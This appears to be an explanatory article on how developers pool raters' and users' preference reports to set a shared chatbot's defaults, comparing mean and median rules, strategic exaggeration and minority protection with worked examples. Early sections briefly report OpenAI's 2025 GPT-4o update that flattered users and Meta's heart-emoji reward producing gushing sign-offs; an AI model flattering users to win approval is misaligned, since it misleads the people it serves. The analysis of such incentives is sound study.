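# Unequal strategic sophistication among contributors to a shared AI model

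## How reports are averaged and why exaggeration pays

A shared AI model is a single system that many people help to shape and all of them use. ChatGPT and Claude, chatbots made by the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, are examples. Users can adjust some of a chatbot's manner for themselves, but its defaults (how blunt it is, how readily it refuses, how much it flatters) reach nearly everyone who uses it. People disagree about those defaults, so a developer that asks them has to combine many answers into one. Averaging is an obvious way to do this, but someone who overstates what they want pulls the average further than someone who reports it accurately.

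### How people's input reaches a model

A contributor is anyone whose reported preference helps determine a shared model's behaviour. Developers collect these preferences from paid raters, ordinary users and, occasionally, members of the public invited to a consultation.

Paid raters mostly work within reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard approach. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer pools all raters' choices and trains the chatbot on them, either directly or through a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters prefer. Anthropic engages crowd workers through outside platforms for such "preference selection", according to its *Claude Opus 5 system card* (July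 2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), but not all of their work was rating, since most of them could also hold open-ended conversations with the models.

Users contribute too, usually by pressing a button under an answer. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users next to information from human trainers. Anthropic (2026) states that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback. Neither company discloses in these documents how much one person's feedback counts.

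On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that training scores each answer on several reward signals, whose weights shape the model's final behaviour. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had held flattery in check, an effect that did not require users to exaggerate their ratings.

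The fullest account of training on users' reactions comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took conversations with the Meta AI chatbot and marked each answer 1 if the user had given it a heart emoji and 0 if not. They trained a reward model on a million such examples to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart, and then trained a chatbot partly on that estimate.

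Public consultations are smaller. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes one in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each prompt. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes another, in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot or proposed their own. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it was investing in more mechanisms of this kind.

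### Which of these are averages

Meta's procedure comes closest to averaging reports. Under the loss function that Han and colleagues used, a model trained to predict ones and zeros does best when it predicts the share of ones among similar cases, which is their mean. The estimate isn't an exact average of users' opinions, though. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the researchers raised hearts to 10% of the training data, and silence counts as a zero whatever the user thought. The estimate is also only one part of what the model was trained on. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the heart score had 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests, the rate of hearts still rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Heavy weighting also produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

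OpenAI also uses real averages in its small trials of new models, where it compares aggregate rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But staff use those figures to inform a decision, and no formula automatically converts them into the model's behaviour.

RLHF only resembles averaging. A rater's choice between two answers shows which one the rater prefers and leaves out by how much. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, gives each answer *y* a score *u*(*y*) and assumes that a rater prefers *y* to *y′* with probability

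σ(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*y′*)), where σ(*a*) = e^*a* / (1 + e^*a*).

The developer fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, as if a single person had made them all. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) both liken the result to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A earns 6 points, B earns 7 and C earns 2, so B wins even though three of the five voters put A first. The Borda count averages ranks rather than the settings people want, but it also rewards misreporting. If A's three supporters falsely put B last, A wins with 6 points against 5 for C and 4 for B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that raters who understand the rule could shape a model in a similar way, through their labels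 and their choice of comparisons.

Raters also differ from the people they stand in for. They often follow written guidelines, as Han and colleagues point out, so a label may reflect the guideline more than the rater's own taste. When the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model follows whatever rule the pooling implies, "not society's preferences", in the words of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

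In OpenAI's consultation, researchers and an AI model looked for places where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, and turned these into proposed changes. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Because OpenAI did not average the rankings, an extreme one had no fixed arithmetical effect. The project concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared, so a minority's view had little chance of becoming a proposal.

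A plain mean of what people ask for is a simplified stand-in for procedures in which many small inputs add up. None of these developers sets a model's behaviour this way, but the mean is worth studying because the incentives it creates can be worked out exactly.

### The mean rule and the median rule

Take one feature of a model that varies by degrees, such as how bluntly it criticises a user's work, and put it on a scale from 0 (always gentle) to 1 (always blunt). Each contributor has a preferred setting, the point they truly want, and the further the outcome lies from it, the worse for them. Each sends in a report, which need not be the truth. Under the mean rule the outcome is the average of all reports:

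outcome = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of contributors. Under the median rule the outcome is the middle report when all of them stand in order. (With an even number there are two middle reports, and the rule takes the lower.)

A sincere contributor reports their preferred setting, while a strategic one chooses whichever report brings the outcome closest to it. Suppose five people prefer settings of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. If all are sincere, the mean is 0.44 and the median is 0.4. The table shows what happens when one of them reports strategically under the mean rule while the other four stay sincere.

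| Person | Preferred setting | Strategic report | Mean rule gives | Median rule gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Carla | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Dan | 0.6 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| Eve | 0.9 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.4 |

Everyone in the table gains by exaggerating under the mean rule. Dan gains most because he has the most room to exaggerate, which is the distance between his preferred setting and the end of the scale he pulls towards. His room is 0.4, and Eve's is only 0.1. Eve wants a blunter model than Dan does, but she can shift the mean only slightly by exaggerating because her honest report is already near the end of the scale.

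In general, changing a report from *r* to *r′* moves the mean by (*r′* − *r*)/*N*. Reports lie between 0 and 1, so one person can move the mean by at most 1/*N*, and only by going from one end of the scale to the other. Someone who starts from their preferred setting can move it by at most their room to exaggerate divided by *N*. For Dan that is 0.4/5, or 0.08, the increase from 0.44 to 0.52.

Carla's case is different, because a report of 0 would carry the outcome past the point she wants. The economists Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, work out the best report for every case. Write *p* for a person's preferred setting and *S* for the sum of everyone else's reports divided by *N*. With equal weights, the best report is:

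- 0, if *p* is below *S*;
- *N*(*p* − *S*), if *p* lies between *S* and *S* + 1/*N*;
- 1, if *p* is above *S* + 1/*N*.

For Carla, *S* is 0.36, so her best report is 5 × (0.4 − 0.36), or 0.2, and she gets exactly what she wants. With a thousand contributors, the middle band is only 0.001 wide, so almost every strategic person reports one end of the scale. Renault and Trannoy assume that voters know one another's tastes, which no chatbot user does. In a large group, though, a strategic person only needs to guess whether the outcome will fall above or below their own preferred setting.

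### Why the median gives no such reward

Under the median rule, Dan gains nothing by reporting 1, because his report was already above the median. He could move the median by reporting less than 0.4, but that would lower it, away from what he wants. Anyone else above the median can likewise only lower it, and anyone below can only raise it. Carla, whose report is the median, already has her preferred setting, and the table shows how much worse off she would be if she exaggerated.

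The median rule is what economists call strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. This is because the rule responds to which side of a given point each report falls on and ignores how far away the report lies. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same idea for AI models with many features. If a rule counts only the direction of each person's vote on each question, overstating the strength of a vote achieves nothing.

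The result holds only if each person has one preferred setting and finds outcomes worse the further they are from it in either direction. It can fail for someone who most wants a gentle model (0.1), would settle for a blunt one (0.9) and finds anything in between useless. If two others report 0.5 and 0.9, a sincere report of 0.1 gives a median of 0.5, the outcome this person likes least. Reporting 0.9 instead raises the median to 0.9, which they prefer, so they gain by misreporting even under the median rule.

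### What averaging offers a minority

The median ignores how far reports lie from it, which can leave a minority without influence. Suppose 51 people in 100 want a setting of 0.2 and 49 want 0.9. The median is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the 49 wanted 0.3 or 1, or did not report at all. The mean of sincere reports is 0.543, and each of the 49 has raised it a little. A minority here means a group whose preferred settings all lie on one side of the median preferred setting. Minority protection is how much closer the outcome is to what the group wants than it would be under the median rule. For these 49 people, the distance falls from 0.7 to 0.357, a protection of 0.343.

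This is why Renault and Trannoy studied averaging. Their example is a town that must divide its school budget between Arabic and Hebrew schools. If each voter cares about only one kind of school, majority voting funds only the majority's kind, even though both communities pay the taxes. Under averaging, every minority ballot affects the split. They also found real cases of averaging, such as Ontario, where households could choose whether their property tax went to the public or the separate school board. The final split was therefore an average of their choices, weighted by tax paid. Like a budget split, a model's bluntness can vary by degrees, but averaging is poorly suited to yes-or-no matters, such as whether the model answers a particular request.

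The statistician Francis Galton made an older case against averaging in *One Vote, One Value* (1907). A chapter of a later biography, *Statistical Investigations*, quotes his complaint that the mean gives power to "cranks" in "proportion to their crankiness". He favoured the median, because a majority of voters finds any other figure either too high or too low. In the example above, 51 people out of 100 would want 0.543 lowered. But his complaint conflates two kinds of people whom the mean rule treats identically. Some report 1 because they want 1, and counting them in full is the whole attraction of averaging for a minority. Others want 0.6 but report 1 because that moves the mean closer to 0.6.

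One person can move the mean by at most 1/*N*, but many people exaggerating in the same direction can move it much further. If a tenth of all contributors each exaggerate by 0.4 in the same direction, the mean moves by 0.04, whether they are 5 people out of 50 or 5,000 out of 50,000. Renault and Trannoy prove that averaging can still protect a minority when everyone is strategic. Real contributors, however, differ in whether they know the rule, think of exaggerating and are willing to do it. What happens to the outcome, and to the minority, when only some of them exaggerate?

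## What averaging gives a minority when everyone exaggerates

Under the mean rule, anyone who exaggerates alone gains by it. When everyone exaggerates, high and low reports pull against each other, and some people end up worse off than if all had been honest. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eve, suppose Dan and Eve, who want 0.6 and 0.9, report 1, and the other three report 0. The mean is then 0.4, down from 0.44 with honest reports. This leaves Dan and Eve worse off, and neither can undo the loss, since a lower report from either would lower the mean further. The median rule would also have given 0.4, so these two no longer do better under averaging.

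Some minorities fare better than this. Renault and Trannoy worked out where the mean ends up when everyone is strategic, and which minorities still gain from averaging.

### Why almost everyone reports 0 or 1

In their model, each person has a preferred setting and a weight, the fraction of the average that their report makes up. With *N* people weighted equally, each weight is 1/*N*. Everyone reports at the same time. The economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which nobody can bring the outcome closer to their preferred setting by changing only their own report.

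Suppose the reports are in equilibrium and the outcome is *y*. Anyone who wants more than *y* must be reporting 1, because otherwise they could raise their report a little and move the outcome towards what they want. Likewise, anyone who wants less than *y* must be reporting 0. Only a person who wants exactly *y* can be reporting something in between. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for averages over several features at once in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*. If no two people want the same thing, everyone, with at most one exception, reports a point on the edge of what the rules allow, and the exception gets exactly what they want.

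When people share a preferred setting, more than one set of reports can be in equilibrium, but the outcome is always the same. Suppose 0.3 and 0.5 were both equilibrium outcomes. At 0.5, everyone who wants less than 0.5 reports 0, so the people who want 0.5 or more must hold at least half of the total weight. At 0.3, all of those people want more than the outcome, so they report 1. That makes the mean at least 0.5, so the outcome cannot be 0.3. The same reasoning excludes any other pair.

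### From four people to a large population

Renault and Trannoy illustrate the result with four people of equal weight who want 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. To find the outcome, we add up people's weights, starting with the person who wants the highest setting, until the total is at least as large as the next person's preferred setting. The person who wants 0.8 has a weight of 0.25. The next person wants 0.6, which is more than 0.25, so we add their weight too, bringing the total to 0.5. The third wants only 0.4, so we stop there. The first two people report 1, the other two report 0, and the outcome is 0.5.

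In symbols, if the adding stops at person *k*, the outcome is

*y* = min(*pₖ*, *Wₖ*),

where *pₖ* is that person's preferred setting and *Wₖ* is the combined weight of everyone added so far. The minimum covers cases in which a report of 1 from person *k* would carry the outcome past the point they want. They then report less and get their preferred setting exactly. Here *pₖ* is 0.6 and *Wₖ* is 0.5, so the outcome is 0.5. Honest reports would also have averaged 0.5, because the upward exaggerations (0.2 and 0.4) cancel the downward ones (0.4 and 0.2). The median rule would have given 0.4.

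The same outcome is also a median. With equal weights, it is the middle number of a list containing everyone's preferred settings and the fractions 1/*N*, 2/*N* and so on up to (*N* − 1)/*N*. For the four people, the list is 0.2, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8, with 0.5 in the middle. A developer could also collect reports and compute this median directly. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) study that rule in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* and show that it is strategyproof. People who exaggerate under the mean rule therefore get the same outcome as they would by reporting honestly under the median rule.

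In a large population with varied preferences, the weight of any one person hardly matters and the result becomes very simple:

*y* = 1 − *F*(*y*),

where *F*(*y*) is the share of people whose preferred setting is at most *y*. The right-hand side is then the share who want more than *y*. They all report 1 and the others report 0, so the mean of the reports equals their share. The outcome settles where the setting and the share of people who want more than it are the same number. There is only one such point, because the higher the setting, the fewer people want more.

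Suppose preferred settings are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. At a setting of one third, exactly a third of the people want a higher setting, so the outcome is about 0.33. The mean and median of their true preferences are both 0.25. Exaggeration raises the outcome because nobody wants a setting above 0.5, which leaves people who pull upwards much more room to exaggerate than people who pull downwards.

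### Which minorities still gain

Renault and Trannoy count a minority as protected if a switch from the median rule to the mean rule moves the outcome towards it, without going past the minority's own median preferred setting. At least half of its members then gain from the switch. For a minority that wants a high setting, they prove that this happens whenever

median preferred setting of everyone < minority's share of the total weight < minority's own median.

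The condition is easiest to understand when every member of the minority reports 1 and everyone else reports 0. The mean then equals the minority's share. If that share is larger than the overall median, the minority does better than under the median rule. If it is also smaller than the minority's own median, the outcome does not overshoot what the minority's median member wants.

The table applies the model to four groups of 100 people with equal weights. In each group, the minority is the people who want the highest setting.

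| Preferred settings | Median rule | Mean, all sincere | Mean, all strategic | Protection, all sincere | Protection, all strategic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 want 0.2, 49 want 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.543 | 0.49 | 0.343 | 0.29 |
| 90 want 0.2, 10 want 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 60 want 0.2, 30 want 0.5, 10 want 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 40 want 0.3, 45 want 0.7, 15 want 1 | 0.7 | 0.585 | 0.6 | −0.115 | −0.1 |

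The minority of 49 meets the condition, since 0.49 lies between 0.2 and 0.9. When everyone exaggerates, the minority loses some of its protection, because its members can exaggerate by only 0.1 each, while the other 51 can exaggerate by 0.2. It still keeps most of what honest averaging would have given it.

A minority of 10 gains nothing from averaging when the other 90 people want 0.2, because its share of the group, 0.1, is below the median preference, 0.2. If the ten report 1 and all 90 report 0, the outcome is 0.1, which is lower than the 90 want. They can get exactly 0.2 by reporting about 0.11 on average. The ten can't raise the outcome because they are already reporting the maximum.

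Small minorities can still gain if they have allies. When 30 of the 90 want 0.5 instead of 0.2, they also report 1, and the outcome rises to 0.4. The minority of 10 is then better off than if everyone had been honest, even though its share is below the median. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for protection.

The 15 people who want 1 are worse off under averaging whether or not anyone exaggerates. With equal weights and a large population, the strategic outcome always lies between the median and the middle of the scale. If the median is 0.7, averaging pulls the outcome down towards 0.5, away from people who want more than 0.7. The wording of the question is therefore important for a shared model, because whoever decides what 0 and 1 mean on a scale of bluntness also decides where the middle lies, and therefore which minorities averaging can help.

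A small minority can also meet the condition on its own if the majority wants something close to 0. Renault and Trannoy imagine a vote on the rate of a property tax for public schools, in which a poor Black minority wants a higher rate than a rich white majority. In a sample of American cities they take from other economists, Black residents made up 10.4% of the population on average. A minority with that share of the vote would gain from averaging if the majority's preferred rate were below 10.4% and the outcome did not exceed the rate the minority wanted.

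### Caps and floors on reports

When the condition fails, Renault and Trannoy propose limiting the reports people may send. A cap is the highest report allowed and a floor is the lowest.

A cap helps when a few extreme members pull the outcome past what the rest of their minority wants. Suppose 55 people in 100 want 0.1, 23 want 0.15 and 22 want 0.9. The last two groups form a minority of 45, whose median is 0.15. If everyone is strategic, the 22 report 1, everyone else reports 0, and the average is 0.22. That is further from 0.15 than the median rule's 0.1, so the 23, who are most of the minority, are worse off than under the median rule. With a cap of 0.3, all 45 report 0.3, the other 55 report 0, and the average is 0.135. Both minority groups are now better off than under the median rule, though the 22 would prefer no cap.

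A floor, or minimum allowed report, helps a minority that is too small to move the average by exaggerating. When 10 people want 0.9 and 90 want 0.2, a floor of 0.2 stops the 90 from cancelling the minority's influence, and the outcome rises from 0.2 to 0.28. Any floor above about 0.11 raises the outcome at least slightly, whereas under the median rule the floor must exceed 0.2 to have any effect. Renault and Trannoy prove in general that where a minority needs a floor, averaging can protect it with a lower one than the median rule would require.

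A floor rules out some outcomes even if everyone wants them. If all 100 people come to want a setting of 0.05, a floor of 0.2 keeps the outcome at 0.2 and leaves them all worse off. Choosing a good floor also requires knowing how large the minority is and what each group wants. Renault and Trannoy expect a community to settle this in advance, in something like a constitution, where the majority gives up part of its future influence to keep the peace. A developer could impose a floor by removing the lowest answers from a questionnaire, but it would need to get the same information from people who have a reason to exaggerate.

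Renault and Trannoy also apply a cap to a real dispute over how much the European Union should spend on its poorer regions in the 1990s. They assume that five countries, with 40.8% of the votes in the Council, where the governments decide, wanted more than the eventual figure and seven wanted less. With requests capped at 1% of the EU's GDP, averaging would give about 0.41%. The governments agreed on about 0.4%. But Renault and Trannoy had no clear basis for choosing 1% as the cap, so the match is not strong evidence that political compromises work like averages.

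### How far exaggeration can move the outcome

A developer that averages reports might want to know how far the result can be from the average of what people truly want. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, give limits for a large population in which everyone is strategic. If the true average is *μ*, the outcome *y* satisfies

1 − √(1 − *μ*) ≤ *y* ≤ √*μ*.

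The upper limit follows from the large-population formula. When the outcome is *y*, a share *y* of the people want at least *y*, so the true average is at least *y* × *y*. The same argument from the other end of the scale gives the lower limit. For a true average of 0.5, the outcome lies between 0.29 and 0.71.

The median has no such limits when the true average is 0.5. If just over half of people want 0 and the rest want 1, the median is 0, and if just over half want 1 and the rest want 0, it is 1. Averaging gives about 0.5 in both cases, because everyone already wants an endpoint of the scale and can't exaggerate further. But the median is sometimes closer to the true average than the average of strategic reports is. Suppose 60% of people want settings spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40% all want 0.4. The true average is 0.28 and the median is 0.33, while averaging strategic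 reports gives 0.4.

The introduction to the 2011 paper puts the largest possible gap between the outcome and the true average at 0.21, but the paper's formula allows a gap of 0.25. This happens when half of the people want 0.5 and half want 0, because the true average is 0.25 but the outcome is 0.5. No strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller gap, according to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022).

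These limits apply to the outcome as a whole and guarantee nothing to a minority. Suppose 71 people in 100 want 0.7 and 29 want 0. Honest averaging would give 0.497, which is much better for the 29 than the median of 0.7. When everyone is strategic, the 71 raise their reports until the outcome is exactly 0.7, and the 29 can't lower theirs in response because they are already at 0. The outcome is still within the limits, but it equals the median, so the minority no longer gains anything from averaging.

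### Taxes that work by averaging

Taxpayers in Spain, like those who pay Ontario's school tax, could decide where some of their money went. According to Renault and Trannoy, they could choose whether the Catholic Church or non-governmental organisations received up to 0.5% of their income tax.

Italy sets aside 0.8% of income tax for the state and a list of religious bodies. In 2026 this came to about €1.6 billion, as Teleborsa's *8 per mille, erogati 1,6 miliardi di euro* (2026) reports from Finance Ministry data. Only about 40% of the 42 million taxpayers made a valid choice. The state divides the remaining money in the same proportions as the money from those who chose. As a result, the 27% of taxpayers who picked the Catholic Church directed about 67% of the fund to it. Of the Church's €1.06 billion, €433 million came from people who chose it and €629 million from people who left the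 form blank, according to Informazione Fiscale's *8 per mille, cresce lo Stato e cala la Chiesa*.

Renault and Trannoy's model weights each vote by the tax the voter pays. Italy instead pools the money and gives every signature the same value, whatever the taxpayer's income, as the secularist association UAAR explains in *Come funziona l'8 per mille?*. This is closer to an equally weighted mean over the taxpayers who make a choice.

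These systems cannot show whether people exaggerate, because a taxpayer who has to pick one recipient can only report 0 or 1. Someone who wants the Church to receive 60% of the fund would sincerely pick the Church, but someone strategic with the same wish would pick the state, since the Church already gets more than 60%. A thumbs-up has the same limitation, since it doesn't show whether a user is reacting to an answer or trying to shift the model. The comparison is weaker for people who give no response, because Italy's blank forms leave the proportions unchanged, whereas Meta's training on heart emojis counted every missing heart as a zero.

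A French training tax comes closer to a test. Firms must pay it but can divide it among as many schools and training programmes as they like, yet most, especially small ones, give all of it to one. Renault and Trannoy see this as consistent with their prediction of extreme reports. The support is weak, since a small firm may simply care about only one school or want to avoid paperwork.

In Ontario and Saskatchewan, where the separate school boards were Catholic, households that paid more tax had more influence. Catholics were poorer than average, and Renault and Trannoy conclude that the system might have given them less than a majority vote would have, though they think this unlikely if the majority wanted to give Catholic schools almost nothing. Contributors to a shared model can also have unequal weights. Someone who rates answers every day supplies more training data than someone who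 rates them once a month, so a minority that rates less often has a smaller weight than its share of contributors.

### What people must know and what they must do

Renault and Trannoy's 2003 model assumes that everyone is strategic and knows everyone else's preferred setting. *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) relaxes the second assumption, so that each person knows only their own preferred setting and how other people's are distributed. As the population grows, the outcome still approaches the same value as in the 2003 model. Li and colleagues calculate that nearly all members of a large group still report 0 or 1 when preferred settings are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale.

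People can reach the equilibrium by trial and error. Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013) prove in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules* that if people revise their reports in turn, each choosing the best response to the others' current reports, they always reach it. Li and colleagues point out that nobody needs to know what the others truly want to do this. Users of a chatbot don't see one another's reports either, but they do see how the current model behaves, and a user who finds it far too gentle has enough reason to report 1.

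The assumption that everyone is strategic is much harder to relax. The formula *y* = 1 − *F*(*y*) counts everyone who wants more than the outcome as reporting 1 and everyone who wants less as reporting 0, so it doesn't fit an honest report of 0.6. The protection condition also doesn't apply to a minority that reports honestly while others exaggerate, because that minority adds less to the mean than its share of the weight.

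## What happens when only some contributors exaggerate

Honest reports add a fixed amount to the mean, and the contributors who exaggerate compete to determine the rest. How well a minority is protected therefore depends on who exaggerates as well as how many do. Renault and Trannoy assume that everyone is strategic, so the formula, examples and limits below are original calculations based on their results.

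### The outcome in a mixed group

Let *s* be the share of contributors who are strategic, and *m* the average preferred setting of the sincere ones. In a large group, a strategic person who wants more than the outcome *y* reports 1, and one who wants less reports 0. The average report of the strategic people is therefore the share of them who want more than *y*, written *G*(*y*). The sincere people's average report is *m*. Weighting the two averages by the size of each group gives

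*y* = *s* × *G*(*y*) + (1 − *s*) × *m*.

This is the honest mean if nobody is strategic, and it becomes the formula *y* = 1 − *F*(*y*) from the previous section if everyone is.

The equation has only one solution because, as when everyone is strategic, the right-hand side never increases as *y* rises. If many strategic people share a preferred setting, *G*(*y*) drops suddenly at that point, and the right-hand side can jump from above *y* to below it. If it does, the outcome is the shared setting. Many combinations of reports from the people who prefer that setting can produce this outcome, but their average report is always the same.

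Suppose *K* of the *N* contributors in a small group are strategic, and let *c* be the sum of the sincere reports divided by *N*. The outcome is exactly the median of the strategic contributors' preferred settings and the values *c*, *c* + 1/*N*, *c* + 2/*N* and so on up to *c* + *K*/*N*. These values are the outcomes that would result if none, one, two and so on up to all *K* of the strategic contributors reported 1 and the rest of them reported 0.

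If, of the four people who want 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, only those who want 0.8 and 0.4 are strategic, the sincere reports contribute (0.6 + 0.2)/4, or 0.2. The outcome is the middle value of the list 0.2, 0.4, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.8, which is 0.45, down from 0.5 with honest reports. The outcome moves away from what the person who wants 0.8 prefers, even though they exaggerate, because they can raise their report by only 0.2 while the person who wants 0.4 can lower theirs by 0.4.

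### When every group is equally strategic

If the same share of every group is strategic, the outcome always lies between the honest mean and the outcome when everyone exaggerates. Suppose universal exaggeration would lower the outcome. At the honest mean, the right-hand side of the equation is smaller than *y*, so the solution must be lower. At the outcome with universal exaggeration, the right-hand side is larger than *y* because the sincere people still raise it, so the solution must be higher. The same reasoning works in reverse if universal exaggeration would raise the outcome.

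A developer in this position could work out both extremes and know that the actual outcome lay between them. But when one side is more strategic than the other, the outcome can fall outside that range, as it does in the next example.

### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 60 people want a model with a bluntness of 0.3 and 40 want 0.8. The median rule gives 0.3. The table shows what the mean rule gives, depending on who is strategic.

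| Who is strategic | Outcome | Protection of the 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Only the 40 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Only the 60 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

If only the majority exaggerates, the minority gets almost nothing more from averaging than it would from the median rule. If only the minority exaggerates, it gets more from averaging than it would if everyone were honest.

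The two sides do not have equal power to exaggerate. Each of the 60 can lower their report by 0.3, which moves the mean by 0.18 if they all do it. Each of the 40 can raise theirs by only 0.2, which moves the mean by 0.08. If a fraction *a* of the majority and a fraction *b* of the minority exaggerate, the outcome is

*y* = 0.50 − 0.18*a* + 0.08*b*.

Even if all 40 contributors in the minority exaggerate, about 27 of the 60 in the majority can cancel their effect by exaggerating too. Equal skill doesn't protect the minority either. If half of each group exaggerates, the outcome is 0.45, and the minority loses a quarter of the protection that honest averaging gave it.

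One member of the majority who learns to exaggerate moves the outcome by only 0.003, which is hardly worth the effort. If ten organise to exaggerate together, the outcome falls from 0.50 to 0.47 and the minority's protection falls from 0.20 to 0.17. The other 50 need not help or know about it. Ten organised members of the minority would raise the outcome by only 0.02.

### A minority that cannot answer back

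Some minorities can't exaggerate because they already want the highest possible setting. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, 20 people want 1 and 80 want 0.3. If everyone is sincere, the mean is 0.44. If the 80 are strategic, their reports average 0.125, which brings the mean down to 0.30, the same as the median. If they all reported 0, the mean would fall to 0.20, lower than they want.

The 20 can do nothing about this, whether or not they are strategic, because they already report 1. Their protection depends entirely on how many of the others are honest. Each member of the 80 who reports 0 lowers the mean by 0.003, so 47 of them can remove that protection by bringing the mean down to 0.30, even if the other 33 report honestly.

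Galton would have called these 20 people cranks. They send in the most extreme reports, but none of them is exaggerating. The moderates distort the result because their true views leave them room to exaggerate. Renault and Trannoy similarly argue that when everyone in a group is strategic, people who want something near the middle of the scale have the most power to pull the average, because they are far from both ends.

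### When averaging is worse than the median

In both cases so far, the minority does at least as well as under the median rule, because the majority wants exactly the median and has no reason to pull the result past it. This changes if the people who exaggerate want something on the far side of the median.

Suppose 45 people want 0.3, 10 want 0.5 and 45 want 0.7. The median is 0.5, and so is the mean if everyone reports honestly. If everyone is strategic, the two large groups cancel each other out and the ten in the middle keep the outcome at 0.5. Someone who compared only these two cases would see no reason to worry about exaggeration.

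| Who is strategic | Outcome | Distance from 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Only those who want 0.3 | 0.365 | 0.335 |
| Those who want 0.3 and those who want 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.285 |
| Only those who want 0.7 | 0.635 | 0.065 |

If only the group that wants 0.3 is strategic, the people who want 0.7 end up 0.335 from their preferred setting under the mean rule, compared with 0.2 under the median rule, so their protection is −0.135. The group that wants 0.3 is also a minority by the definition used here, and it gains 0.135, so the mean rule protects whichever of these two minorities is strategic.

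When everyone is strategic and has equal weight, the outcome in a large group is guaranteed to lie between the median and the middle of the scale. That guarantee also fails in this example, where the median and the middle are both 0.5 but the outcome is 0.365.

The ten people in the middle can limit the damage if they are strategic, because each can shift their report by up to 0.5 in either direction. Suppose 16 of the people who want 0.3 report 0 and nobody at the other end exaggerates. This would lower the mean by 0.048, but the ten can restore it to 0.5 by reporting 0.98. When the imbalance is too large, even reporting 1 does not restore the mean, as in the fourth row of the table, where the outcome is only 0.415.

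A small minority can also gain more from its allies' skill at exaggerating than from its own. In the earlier group, where 60 people want 0.2, 30 want 0.5 and 10 want 0.9, the outcome is 0.4 if everyone exaggerates but 0.24 if only the 60 do. Teaching the ten to exaggerate then raises the outcome by 0.01, whereas teaching the 30 raises it by 0.15, because there are more of them and each can raise their report by 0.5 rather than 0.1.

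### How far the outcome can stray

A group's outcome can be further from its true average when only some members exaggerate than when everyone does. In the example with 60 and 40 people, the gap is 0.10 when everyone is strategic and 0.18 when only the majority is. In the last table, it is 0 when everyone is strategic and 0.135 when only one side is.

A developer usually doesn't know what each group wants, though, and might ask how bad things could get for any group with a given true average. The worst case turns out to be no wider than when everyone is strategic. The proof takes one inequality. Let *p* be a person's preferred setting, *r* their report and *y* the outcome. Then, for every contributor,

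*p* ≤ *r* + *y*(1 − *r*).

There are three kinds of contributor to check:

- A sincere person has *p* = *r*, and *y*(1 − *r*) is never negative.
- A strategic person who wants more than *y* reports 1. The right-hand side is then 1, and nobody can want more than 1.
- A strategic person who wants *y* or less has *p* ≤ *y*. The right-hand side can be rewritten as *y* + *r*(1 − *y*), which is at least *y*.

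Now average the inequality over everyone. The average of *p* is the true average *μ*, and the average of *r* is the outcome *y*, so

*μ* ≤ *y* + *y*(1 − *y*) = *y*(2 − *y*).

Because *y*(2 − *y*) equals 1 − (1 − *y*)², this rearranges to

*y* ≥ 1 − √(1 − *μ*).

The same argument from the other end of the scale gives *y* ≤ √*μ*. Renault and Trannoy found these limits for a population in which everyone is strategic. The limits hold no matter which contributors are sincere, though unequal skill does change who loses.

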